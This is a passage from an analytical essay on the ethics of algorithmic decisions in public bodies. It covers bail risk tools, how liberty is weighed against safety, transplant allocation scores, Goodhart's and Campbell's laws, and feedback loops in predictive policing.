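A larger trial wouldn't settle which story is true. It would measure the 50 and the 20 more precisely, but nobody can see both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can count the people the programme harmed. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the range of values that the data allow, and choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some alternative. This cautious approach, like the minimax rule that Jeffrey disliked, can give a lot of weight to a story that is unlikely to be true.

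One objection is that *k* should always be 1. In both stories, a person who joins the programme has a 20% chance of a bad outcome instead of 50%. Anyone who doesn't know which group they belong to would want to join and have no reason to care which story is true. This seems right to me for a voluntary programme, as far as it goes.

A better average outcome is a less convincing justification when the state imposes the decision. Suppose a county removes 100 children from home and fewer of them come to harm as a result. A child who would have been safe at home but is abused in foster care still has a grievance against the county.

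Setting *k* above 1 still allows the state to cause some harm if it prevents enough, so it is weaker than Nozick's side constraints. It also tends to favour inaction. A county that set *k* at 10, for example, would hardly ever remove a child from home, and more children would be hurt there.

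## Combining several goods in one score

The weight *k* compared a harm the state causes with a harm of the same kind that it fails to prevent. Pretrial detention requires a harder comparison, because the court takes away the defendant's liberty to make other people safer. Software can rank every option only if someone combines liberty and safety into one number. Courts rarely do this openly, but transplant services in the United States and the United Kingdom have done it with other goods that are hard to compare.

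### Whether liberty and safety share a scale

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. She calls them incomparable if no positive comparison holds between them, such as one being better or both being equally good. Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" for something close to Chang's "incomparable", which has caused a lot of confusion.

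Chang's distinction matters because things can be comparable without sharing a unit. Probably no unit measures both justice and mercy, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Likewise, people can see without a shared unit that a night in jail is a smaller loss than a murder.

The best-known argument against a common scale starts from cases where neither option seems better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

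Suppose a strict bail policy would prevent 20 more robberies a year than a lenient one but put 300 more people in jail for a week each. Someone might think neither policy is better. If the two were equally good, preventing a 21st robbery would make the strict policy better. But most people who thought neither policy was better would still think so. A single score can't represent that judgment, because any improvement would break a tie.

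Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Some think either one policy is better or the two tie, and we just don't know which. Others think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so close cases have no definite answer. Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

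A score can't represent vagueness or parity, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. It will rank one option above the other even where either choice is defensible. Chang concludes that if the values are incommensurable, cost–benefit analysis is at best a crude guide. Such a guide can still be useful when the options are far apart, so an agency could act on large differences in a score and treat small ones as ties.

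### Whether every decision sets a price

One reply is that courts trade liberty against safety every day, regardless of what philosophers think. A judge who releases a risky defendant accepts some danger to the public for the sake of the defendant's freedom, and refusing to write down how much weight each gets only makes that trade-off harder to see.

Choosing between two goods doesn't show that one is worth a fixed amount of the other. A judge may think the options are on a par and pick one because the hearing has to end, and might choose differently in a similar case the next day. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that release rates in New York City differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. If these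 decisions showed how much liberty is worth relative to other goods, its worth would change when the team unexpectedly lost.

A better argument for a fixed rate is that inconsistency is wasteful. Suppose one judge jails a defendant for 30 days to avoid a 5% chance of a robbery, while another releases a defendant with a 20% chance of committing one in the same period. Jailing the second defendant instead of the first would use the same number of days in jail and reduce the expected number of robberies by 0.15. People who care about both goods should prefer this swap, however they weigh one against the other. A court that applied one rate to every case would leave no such swaps to make.

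This argument doesn't establish what the rate should be. It also depends on the two defendants being interchangeable, which they may not be if one is the only carer for a small child.

### The 2018 bail study and what it left out

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used past New York City cases to look for ways to reduce either crime or jailing without increasing the other. They trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated jailing the riskiest. They estimated that this could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Neither result requires deciding how much liberty is worth relative to safety, because one good improves while the other stays the same.

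The model predicted failure to appear in court, the risk New York law focused on in bail decisions, so "crime" is a misleading word for the main outcome.

The researchers also had no way to know what jailed defendants would have done if released. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who worked on the study, explain that the solution relied on courts assigning cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could take the people whom lenient judges had released and let the model "jail" the riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. They could then compare the outcomes, because the model only removed people from the released group, whose outcomes were on file.

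"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" considers whether judges might have been pursuing some good that its model ignored. If a judge releases a risky defendant because she would lose her job in jail and her children would be put in care, the simulation counts the release as a mistake. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this omitted payoff bias, where a tool seems to beat human decisions because it is judged on only some of what the decision-maker cares about. The paper checks several other goods, including rearrest, violent crime and racial disparities, and the model still does better than the judges.

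That is good evidence against the worry for those goods, but it can't rule out losses that files don't record, such as the children's. Ludwig and Mullainathan think the problem is smaller for bail, where the law names only a few considerations, than for sentencing, where judges also consider remorse and culpability. The gains were also simulated, and in some places that adopted risk tools, decisions returned to their old pattern within a few years.

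### How weights and scales choose the winner

Often no option is best on every good, and then a score needs weights. Suppose a county rates two bail policies from 0 to 1 on each good. Policy X scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on liberty, while Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. If safety has weight *w* and liberty has the rest, the totals are

X: 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

Y: 0.5*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

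X, the strict policy, scores higher when 0.9*w* > 0.5, or when the weight on safety, *w*, is above about 0.56. A committee would therefore get the lenient policy with a weight of 0.55 and the strict one with 0.60. Few people could explain why they prefer one of those weights to the other.

Even after a committee settles on 0.60, the winner still depends on how analysts scale each measure. They often rescale a measure so that the worst option under consideration gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table shows how this affects X and Y. The last row adds a policy Z, which scores 0.1 on safety and 0.7 on liberty. Z is worse than Y on both goods, so nobody would choose it.

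| Scaling, with a weight of 0.60 on safety | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.66 | 0.62 | X |
| Only liberty rescaled | 0.54 | 0.70 | Y |
| Both goods rescaled | 0.60 | 0.40 | X |
| Both goods rescaled, with Z on the list | 0.60 | 0.70 | Y |

X and Y do not change from row to row. Adding Z reverses the result because it widens the safety range, which makes the gap between X and Y look smaller.

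A weight such as "60% on safety" has no meaning until someone defines one point of safety. A committee can instead agree on an exchange rate, such as how many extra weeks in jail it would accept to prevent one robbery. Analysts can then adjust the weights whenever they change a scale, so the ranking stays the same. But the committee has to state how much of people's liberty it would trade for safety, which the percentage had allowed it to avoid.

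Officials can also look at the trade-off without combining the goods. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, at $5 per mile. As in Boston, Black defendants lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending purely to maximise appearances sent more of the money to white defendants. The paper plots a curve of the most appearances the city could gain for each way of dividing the rides between the two groups. Officials still have to pick a point on the curve, but they can see what each choice gives up.

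### Asking people to compare jail with crime

American law requires courts to compare liberty with safety. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, but it didn't say how to weigh the two. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to estimate how much time in detention is as bad as a given crime by asking people to imagine suffering each themselves.

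Megan Stevenson describes the survey design in an episode of UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim of crime. They then chose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being burgled. If they chose the month, the next question raised it to a year. After a few rounds, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers avoided questions about other people, such as whether jail for "George" was worse than a burglary for "Maria", because they expected respondents to assume that George deserved jail.

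The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave answers similar to everyone else's.

These answers imply a threshold for detention. If a crime is as bad as *D* days in jail, detaining someone for *d* days prevents more harm than it causes only when the chance of that crime during those days is greater than *d*/*D*.

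| Crime | As bad as | Chance needed to justify 1 day in jail | Chance needed to justify 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 100% | Impossible: it would have to prevent 14 burglaries |
| Robbery | 3 days | 33% | Impossible: it would have to prevent about 5 robberies |
| Serious assault | 30 days | 3% | 47% |

Shorter detention doesn't help as much as the table suggests, because someone also has less time to commit a crime in one day than in 14.

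No tool finds people so dangerous that jailing them would prevent more harm than it causes. In one study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the highest-risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month each to prevent one of those offences. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal, concludes that this would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

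That figure is probably too high, because it counts only offences that lead to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues' estimates suggest that police make an arrest in a quarter to a third of aggravated assaults. If that applied here, the court would jail 10 to 14 people for each assault it prevented, and detention would still do at least ten times as much harm as it prevented.

This also weakens the objection that the goods are incommensurable. A respondent who answers "30 days" might have been just as happy with 20 or 45, so the exact figure may be partly an artifact of the question. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by that much.

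A more serious objection is that the survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* explains that asking how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered isn't meaningful, since nearly everyone would accept a lifetime. Yet judges may fear these crimes most. If a murder counted as 50 years in jail, about a 1 in 600 chance of one would justify 30 days' detention. A calculation that leaves out murder therefore can't show that detention is almost never worthwhile, though whether any tool can identify people with even that much risk is a separate question.

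The survey also covered only harm to the person jailed and the direct victim. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, lists five drawbacks of pretrial detention: lost freedom, wrongful convictions, later consequences for the defendant, effects on other people, and the expense of running jails. Counting all of them would strengthen the case against detention, but counting the fear that crime causes in a neighbourhood would weaken it. Stevenson and Mayson expect that there are such harms on both sides and that including them wouldn't change the main result, though they didn't measure them.

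Using a survey also requires deciding whose answers to use. Bambauer and Roth (2021) developed a similar survey to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crime. They found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender, as the four researchers acknowledge in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. A median also hides disagreement. Half of the respondents would accept at least the median amount of jail time to avoid the crime, and they might reasonably ask why the other half's view should set bail policy.

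The most basic disagreement is over whether a day in jail should count the same for a defendant as for anyone else. Stevenson and Mayson say it must, because the law presumes defendants innocent and forbids punishing them before trial. They admit that this can seem unjust when there is credible evidence that the defendant threatened somebody. But to justify current practice on the 2.5% figure, a court would have to count a day in jail as only one fortieth as bad for the defendant as for the median respondent.

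### Two scores for transplants

Transplant services must rank patients because there are too few organs. In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US allocation rules, introduced a new score for lungs that gave each patient up to 100 points.

| What earned points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Being likely to die soon without a transplant, judged over one year | 25 |
| Being likely to survive after a transplant, judged over five years | 25 |
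| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| Being close to the donor hospital or otherwise easy to get the lungs to | 10 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |

NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score for livers in 2018. The score estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, and subtracts how long the same patient would live over that period without a transplant. Most livers donated after brain death go to the adult with the largest difference. The score measures benefit rather than risk, and its only unit is days of life.

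The time horizons act as weights in both scores. In the US lung score, urgency and survival have the same maximum number of points, but urgency covers one year and survival covers five. If points rose evenly with each day, a day of life lost while waiting would count five times as much as a day gained after surgery. The actual urgency scale is curved and gives the sickest patients even more. The older US score used a quite different formula, which measured both over one year and counted urgency twice.

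In the UK, the five-year limit has caused a dispute about age. Suppose a younger patient would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, and an older patient would live 1.5 without and 4.2 with. Their scores are 1.2 and 2.7 years, so the older patient gets the liver. But over a whole lifetime the younger patient might gain 30 years and the older one 10. Some patients and doctors have complained that young adults can hardly reach the top of the list however ill they are. Defenders can reply that predictions beyond five years are much less reliable, and that the older patient in this example is in more immediate danger. Both are good points, but neither justifies ignoring the years after the fifth entirely.

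The new American score was also disputed within months. People with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to anyone. After the score took effect, type O patients received fewer transplants than expected, and the network gave them more points later that year. The score already included how hard a patient is to match, so officials could correct the problem by changing one scale.

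An open list also makes it easier to see what is controversial. A parent and a 60-year-old patient can argue about whether being under 18 deserves 20 points. Someone also had to decide which days the UK score would count, but a patient is less likely to notice that decision because a score that only counts days seems more neutral.

### Strict ranking or weighted shares

Some agencies put one group entirely ahead of another instead of setting an exchange rate, which in effect gives the first group an infinite weight. A housing service might offer nothing to single adults until it has housed every family. The philosopher James Griffin called this relation between values "trumping", where any amount of one is worth more than any amount of the other.

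Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compared strict ranking with giving each category a fixed share of places. They used shelter data from a large North American city and supposed that the city could house 5% of the people in its shelters, or 468 people. Under strict ranking, all the places would go to people in families. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, which they chose arbitrarily, about 328 places would go to people in families and 140 to single adults.

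The rule also affected groups not named in it. Refugees in this city were more likely than other people in shelters to be in families. Strict ranking would house about 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people, making refugees 26% more likely to get a place. Under weighted shares, they would be 13% more likely.

Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the gap in percentage points, while people waiting for housing feel the relative difference. They show that a change in budget can affect the two measures very differently. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If the budget grows and both rates rise by one point, the gap is still 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20.

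They warn that under strict ranking these ratios can become "explosive" when resources are scarce, but this is possible only if one group has hardly any members in the top category. Once a budget is too small to serve everyone in that category, further cuts reduce both groups' chances by the same proportion, so the ratio stops changing. In the shelter data it levelled off at a noticeable but not explosive 26%.

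Under weighted shares, a person's chance depends on the size of their category as well as its weight, so a 30% share is small for a category that contains 90% of the applicants. And if families are in much greater danger than single adults, each place reserved for a single adult leaves a family in that danger. The case for shares is strongest when an agency doubts its own ranking, or thinks every applicant's claim is strong enough to deserve some chance.

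### Working out the weights behind past decisions

An agency's past choices may reveal something about its weights even if it has never stated them. If a county chose policy X over Y using the original scores, and considered only safety and liberty, then its weight on safety was above 0.56. Suppose it later chose a policy that scored 0.4 on safety and 0.9 on liberty over one that scored 0.8 and 0.2. That choice makes sense only if the weight was below 0.64. Together, the two decisions put the weight between 0.56 and 0.64. More decisions could narrow the range or show that no single weight fits them all.

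Choices between people are harder to interpret than choices between policies, because an agency may favour a group either because it cares more about that group or because the group gains more from help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separated these two reasons in the case of PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families. They first estimated how much each household benefited, then inferred what weights would explain who received the money. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but their larger benefits more than explained this, and the implied weight on their welfare was lower than for other households.

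The results of an analysis like this depend on which goods the analyst includes. If judges were releasing some defendants for the sake of the defendants' children, and the analyst considered only liberty and safety, the results would overstate how much the judges valued a defendant's liberty. The analysis also can't separate officials' values from the personal consequences they fear. Stevenson points out that a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face bad press or even lose the job, while almost nobody notices a defendant who was jailed needlessly. An analyst who inferred weights from those judges' decisions would find a high weight on safety, but some of it would reflect the judges' concern for their own careers.

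## What happens to a measure once decisions depend on it

A measure may stop being a good guide once jobs, money or liberty depend on it. Judges who fear for their careers pay attention to how others will evaluate their decisions, and so do police officers, teachers and anyone else whose results are measured.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, central banks began steering the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He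 meant this as a joke and based it on limited observation.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997. "Target" here means a goal that people try to hit, not the variable a system predicts. Goodhart attributes the effect to people changing their behaviour to meet the goal. The authorities also want to claim success, so they may overlook manipulation.

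The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed two laws in the 1970s. The first is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that the statistic will also be more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about damage to the measure, and Campbell's second law adds damage to the activity being measured. Campbell gave the example of Soviet factories. A nail factory made large nails when officials judged it by the weight of its output and small ones when they judged it by the number, so customers couldn't get the nails they needed.

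These laws cover at least four different problems. People may change their behaviour to score well, or officials may change what they record. A system's decisions may determine what data it learns from next. Staff may forget what the measure was for.

### Changing behaviour to score well

In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test, so a higher score was no longer good evidence that a pupil had learned more.

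Wang and colleagues imagine a similar case involving a prediction system. Their fictional state of West Dakota abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must pass a driving test and a risk evaluation, in which a model estimates their chance of having an accident within a year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences. But the model relies partly on where applicants live, so some families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to get a better score.

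Suppose 400 teenagers in a wealthy area each have a 5% chance of an accident, and teenagers in a poorer area each have a 10% chance. If 100 teenagers move from the poorer area to the wealthy one and drive as they did before, the average risk in the wealthy area rises to 6%. Address now predicts risk less accurately, and the state has given licences to people the model was meant to refuse.

Some of the other consequences in the story don't involve gaming. Teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the early gains. Wang and colleagues made up these results, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen, and few real families would move house for a licence. Preparing for a measure can also be useful. Practising for a driving test, for example, mostly makes people better drivers. It becomes a problem when the easiest way to improve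 a score does nothing for the aim.

Some tools are easier to game than others. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up" to send them a message, and a defendant can easily guess the safer answer. The PSA uses facts such as age and past convictions, which an officer looks up and the defendant can't change. The officials who create the records have the most influence over the inputs to tools like the PSA.

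### Changing the records

Some American police departments used to be judged by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. A department could raise this rate without making anyone safer. Suppose it has recorded 100 burglaries and solved 20, for a rate of 20%. If officers had not recorded 20 of the burglaries they had no hope of solving, the rate would be 20 out of 80, or 25%. If a burglar they have caught then confesses to 30 of the other recorded burglaries, the rate rises to 50 out of 80, or about 63%.

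In the 1960s, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick documented two ways that police raised their clearance rate. Officers failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crimes. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by admitting to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. This fits both of Campbell's laws, because the clearance rate became misleading and courts gave shorter sentences to people who had confessed to more crimes.

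Campbell also cited research that found President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly affected the crime figures. Police left some crimes out and moved others into less serious categories.

A prediction system trained on altered files would learn from the alterations. The system itself could also create an incentive to change what gets recorded. If a county judged its bail policy by new arrests, officers could improve the result by giving informal warnings instead of citations, since the Public Safety Assessment's definition counts a citation as an arrest.

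### When a system creates its own data

Records can become misleading even if everyone is honest, because police find more crime where they look for it. Kristian Lum and William Isaac investigated this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading seller of software for deciding where police patrol. The algorithm is adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby, and police go to the places with the highest predictions.

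To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac built a simulated population matching Oakland, California, and used a national health survey to predict how many drug users lived in each part of the city. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

They then ran the algorithm on Oakland's police records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have had police sent to their areas at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. They next assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the records the software used on later days. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted.

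The 20% was an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) notes, the study didn't involve any predictions that police had actually received. PredPol also didn't predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because a health survey was available for comparison, and that reports from the public may be uneven too. That is a fair reply about bias in the starting data, but it doesn't address the feedback, because a patrol can't directly add to the burglaries that residents report.

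Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback with a simple model. A town has one officer and two areas, A and B:

1. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B.
2. Each morning, someone draws a ball and puts it back. The officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
3. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour.

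If the areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, area A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Early luck determines that share because the officer learns only about the area visited.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the patrols are evenly split, on average only 10 of every 21 new balls are red. The officer therefore visits A less often, which makes red balls rarer still. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although a fair split would give A 48% and B 52%.

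This drift can take a very long time. With a gap this small and no balls ever removed, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31-billion-fold, on the average path, for B's share to rise from half to nine tenths. The drift is much faster if old records expire, as PredPol's did. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with expiring records, within 1,000 days all patrols were going to the area with more crime, although its fair share was 57%.

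Reports from residents reduce the problem, because they come in regardless of where the officer is. If reports and crimes discovered by officers count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. If people in one area distrust the police and report less, their area will look safer than it is.

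Since then, researchers have studied police forces that used such software, with mixed results. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler examined a Los Angeles trial in which officers received patrol maps drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled in the areas the algorithm marked, but more crimes also occurred there, so arrests per crime did not rise.

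This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, though the analysts' maps may have been biased too. It is weak evidence about feedback, for two reasons. The maps alternated by day, so any distortion building up in the records could have affected both kinds of day. The software also learned from burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves.

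Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2021) studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that changed which crimes PredPol used to choose boxes for police to patrol. The company kept calculating boxes from the old set of crimes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that police had seen with similar ones they hadn't. Serious crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes that officers were told to patrol, while recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. Patrols can therefore lower or raise the counts that the software uses. If patrols prevent robberies, fewer are recorded and the software sends police elsewhere, but if they mainly uncover traffic offences, software trained on those offences would keep sending police back. Racial gaps in arrests also widened. For serious violence, this was because fewer white people were arrested.

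The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. These differences don't establish feedback, because nobody could tell whether officers had patrolled the areas it flagged, as Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* explains in its account of the same investigation. Runaway feedback loops are well established in models, but these studies did not observe one developing in a real city.

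According to R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, software sold only for predictive policing has largely disappeared. PredPol, renamed Geolitica, stopped existing separately when another company took over its clients and built prediction into a wider set of products.

### Losing sight of the aim

A police chief who hides unsolved burglaries knows that the clearance rate is misleading. It may be worse if the chief comes to believe in the rate. In a 2024 article, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change "value capture". Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over their thinking. For example, someone may buy a fitness tracker to get healthier and end up caring mainly about the daily step count.

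Nguyen thinks such numbers are tempting because they make decisions easier to make and to justify to others. But a number that works across a large institution has to ignore much of what matters in a particular life. People who adopt it stop fitting their values to their own circumstances. His 2026 book, *The Score*, contrasts this with games, where players can care intensely about points and then stop caring when the game ends.

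Part of this account doesn't apply to public bodies. A court shouldn't adjust its values to suit itself, because its aims come from law and defendants are entitled to consistent treatment. A standard imposed from outside can protect defendants from a judge's personal preferences. The more relevant worry is that a public body will mistake the measure for its lawful aim and stop pursuing that aim.

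The American army's "body count" in Vietnam looks like value capture, but it may have been ordinary gaming. Officials introduced the count to replace inflated estimates of enemy casualties with something they could verify. Commanders then used it to judge individual units, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside, or in place of, controlling territory. Officers who pursued a high count may have known it was a poor guide and wanted a good report anyway. The Texarkana contractors argued that raising scores on that one test was the agreed goal, which sounds like value capture but was also a convenient excuse.

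How an organisation responds when it learns that its measure has diverged from its aim can show whether it still cares about the aim or only about the measure. Allegheny County stopped predicting repeat reports because of such a divergence, so it evidently still cared about something beyond the prediction. However, the county tells the public that its removal score predicts harm, which is less reassuring.

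A measure can also shape an aim from the start. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on Peru's system for deciding which households are poor enough for support. They argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and who deserves help. This is a plausible route to value capture, but confirming it would take evidence of how officials understood poverty before and after the system was introduced.

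### Responses that fit a score

A score can also narrow the choice of remedies. Wang and colleagues argue that prediction is better suited to locking people up than to rehabilitating them, and that courts neglect other ways of getting defendants to hearings. A ranking helps a court decide whom to detain, because detention is too costly and harsh to use on everyone. It adds little to text message reminders, which are cheap enough to send to every defendant.

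Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing. If the court jails the 100 with the highest risk scores, and 40 of them would have missed court, it prevents 40 absences and jails 60 people who would have come. If sending everyone a reminder prevented one absence in five, it would also prevent 40 absences, without jailing anybody. The court would need to run an experiment to find out whether reminders work that well.

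Courts can resist the temptation this argument describes. They jailed people before trial long before they had scores, and APPR advises them not to include detention in the PSA's grid. They can also offer more help, such as a lift, to defendants with high scores. But a county that has paid for a score and asks only how to use it may never compare it with a policy that doesn't need a score.

### Is unmeasured judgement any better?

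Defenders of measurement can point out that human discretion has the same faults and that they are harder to see. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that police chiefs have long relied on analysts who often used the same skewed records, and that this often led to unequal policing too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found that predictive software was fairer and more accurate than sending officers to traditional hotspots. However, the software's bias grew faster in most scenarios, so a short trial could make it look better than it would be after several years.

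It is also easier to catch a measure going wrong. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors had done because there was a test to examine. If the contractors had only reported that pupils were doing well, there would have been much less to check. This is a strong argument against abolishing measurement, but only if somebody checks the measures.

Outside audits have uncovered serious failures, often late. In 2012, Chicago's police began scoring residents on their risk of being involved in violence. The city ended the programme in 2019, after its inspector general criticised unreliable scores and poor training. By then, R Street reports, an evaluation of the first version had found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. In Los Angeles, the inspector general had too little data to establish whether PredPol reduced crime. An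 agency that wants a useful audit therefore has to decide what to record before it starts using a system.

Safeguards may also be too weak to withstand the pressure to manipulate a measure. Campbell noted that Chicago took many precautions with its elections and very few with its census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because votes had always determined who got jobs, money and power, while few political decisions had depended on the census until recently.

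A common suggestion is to use several measures. Campbell assumed this would help, though he acknowledged that another researcher doubted it. Judging a nail factory by both the weight and the number of its nails would make the crudest tricks harder, but it wouldn't show whether anyone wanted the nails. An extra measure helps most when the people under pressure don't control it. A victim survey could expose a police force that was leaving crimes off its books, provided the survey was large enough to cover one city. But Campbell expected that if decisions came to depend on surveys, local groups would campaign for particular answers.

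Changing the measure can defeat gaming that depends on knowing it in advance. New questions on the final test would have made the Texarkana contractors' memorised answers useless, although the contractors could still have drilled pupils on similar questions. Jabri's jurisdiction changed which crimes it used to set its patrol boxes without officers noticing. This suggests that such changes can be practical, but nobody tested whether they prevented gaming. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare one year with the next.

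To correct for data shaped by a system's own decisions, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the department drops 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. If crime rates are equal, patrols discover nine times as many crimes in A, but the department keeps only 10% of those and 90% of B's, so the two areas end up with equal numbers. In simulations, this moved PredPol's predictions close to the true rates, though they remained noisy. The method requires police to record which crimes they found themselves, and it can't correct for officers who overlook more crime in one area than in another.

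A department could instead send some patrols to places chosen at random, which would give it data that didn't depend on earlier predictions. But some officers would then spend their shifts in places where they expected to find very little.

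## Who chooses the measure, and with what authority

In many projects the target shifts as the team discovers what data it has, and nobody deliberately chooses it. Passi and Barocas describe this in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, which draws on six months one of them spent working in the data science team of a large American company.

One of the company's businesses sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Some staff thought quality depended on the applicant's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. But few dealers told the company which applicants they had approved, so there were too few labels. The team then turned to credit scores, because market research suggested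 that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The project's goal had changed from improving quality to predicting who had a score above 500.

The company had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, partly because it couldn't legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each applicant's consent. Many applicants fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddles the cutoff. The best models did little better than chance in that range, and the company halted the project. A business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, which nobody had originally set out to do.

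Each step was a sensible response to a practical problem, and none looked like a value judgement. Borrowers had no say in any of them. A borrower might call a lead good if it ended in a loan they could afford, but under the company's definition an unaffordable loan would also be a success. This was one project in a private firm, but public bodies face similar pressures. Allegheny County's developers chose to predict removal from home partly because deaths and near-deaths were too rare to train a model on.

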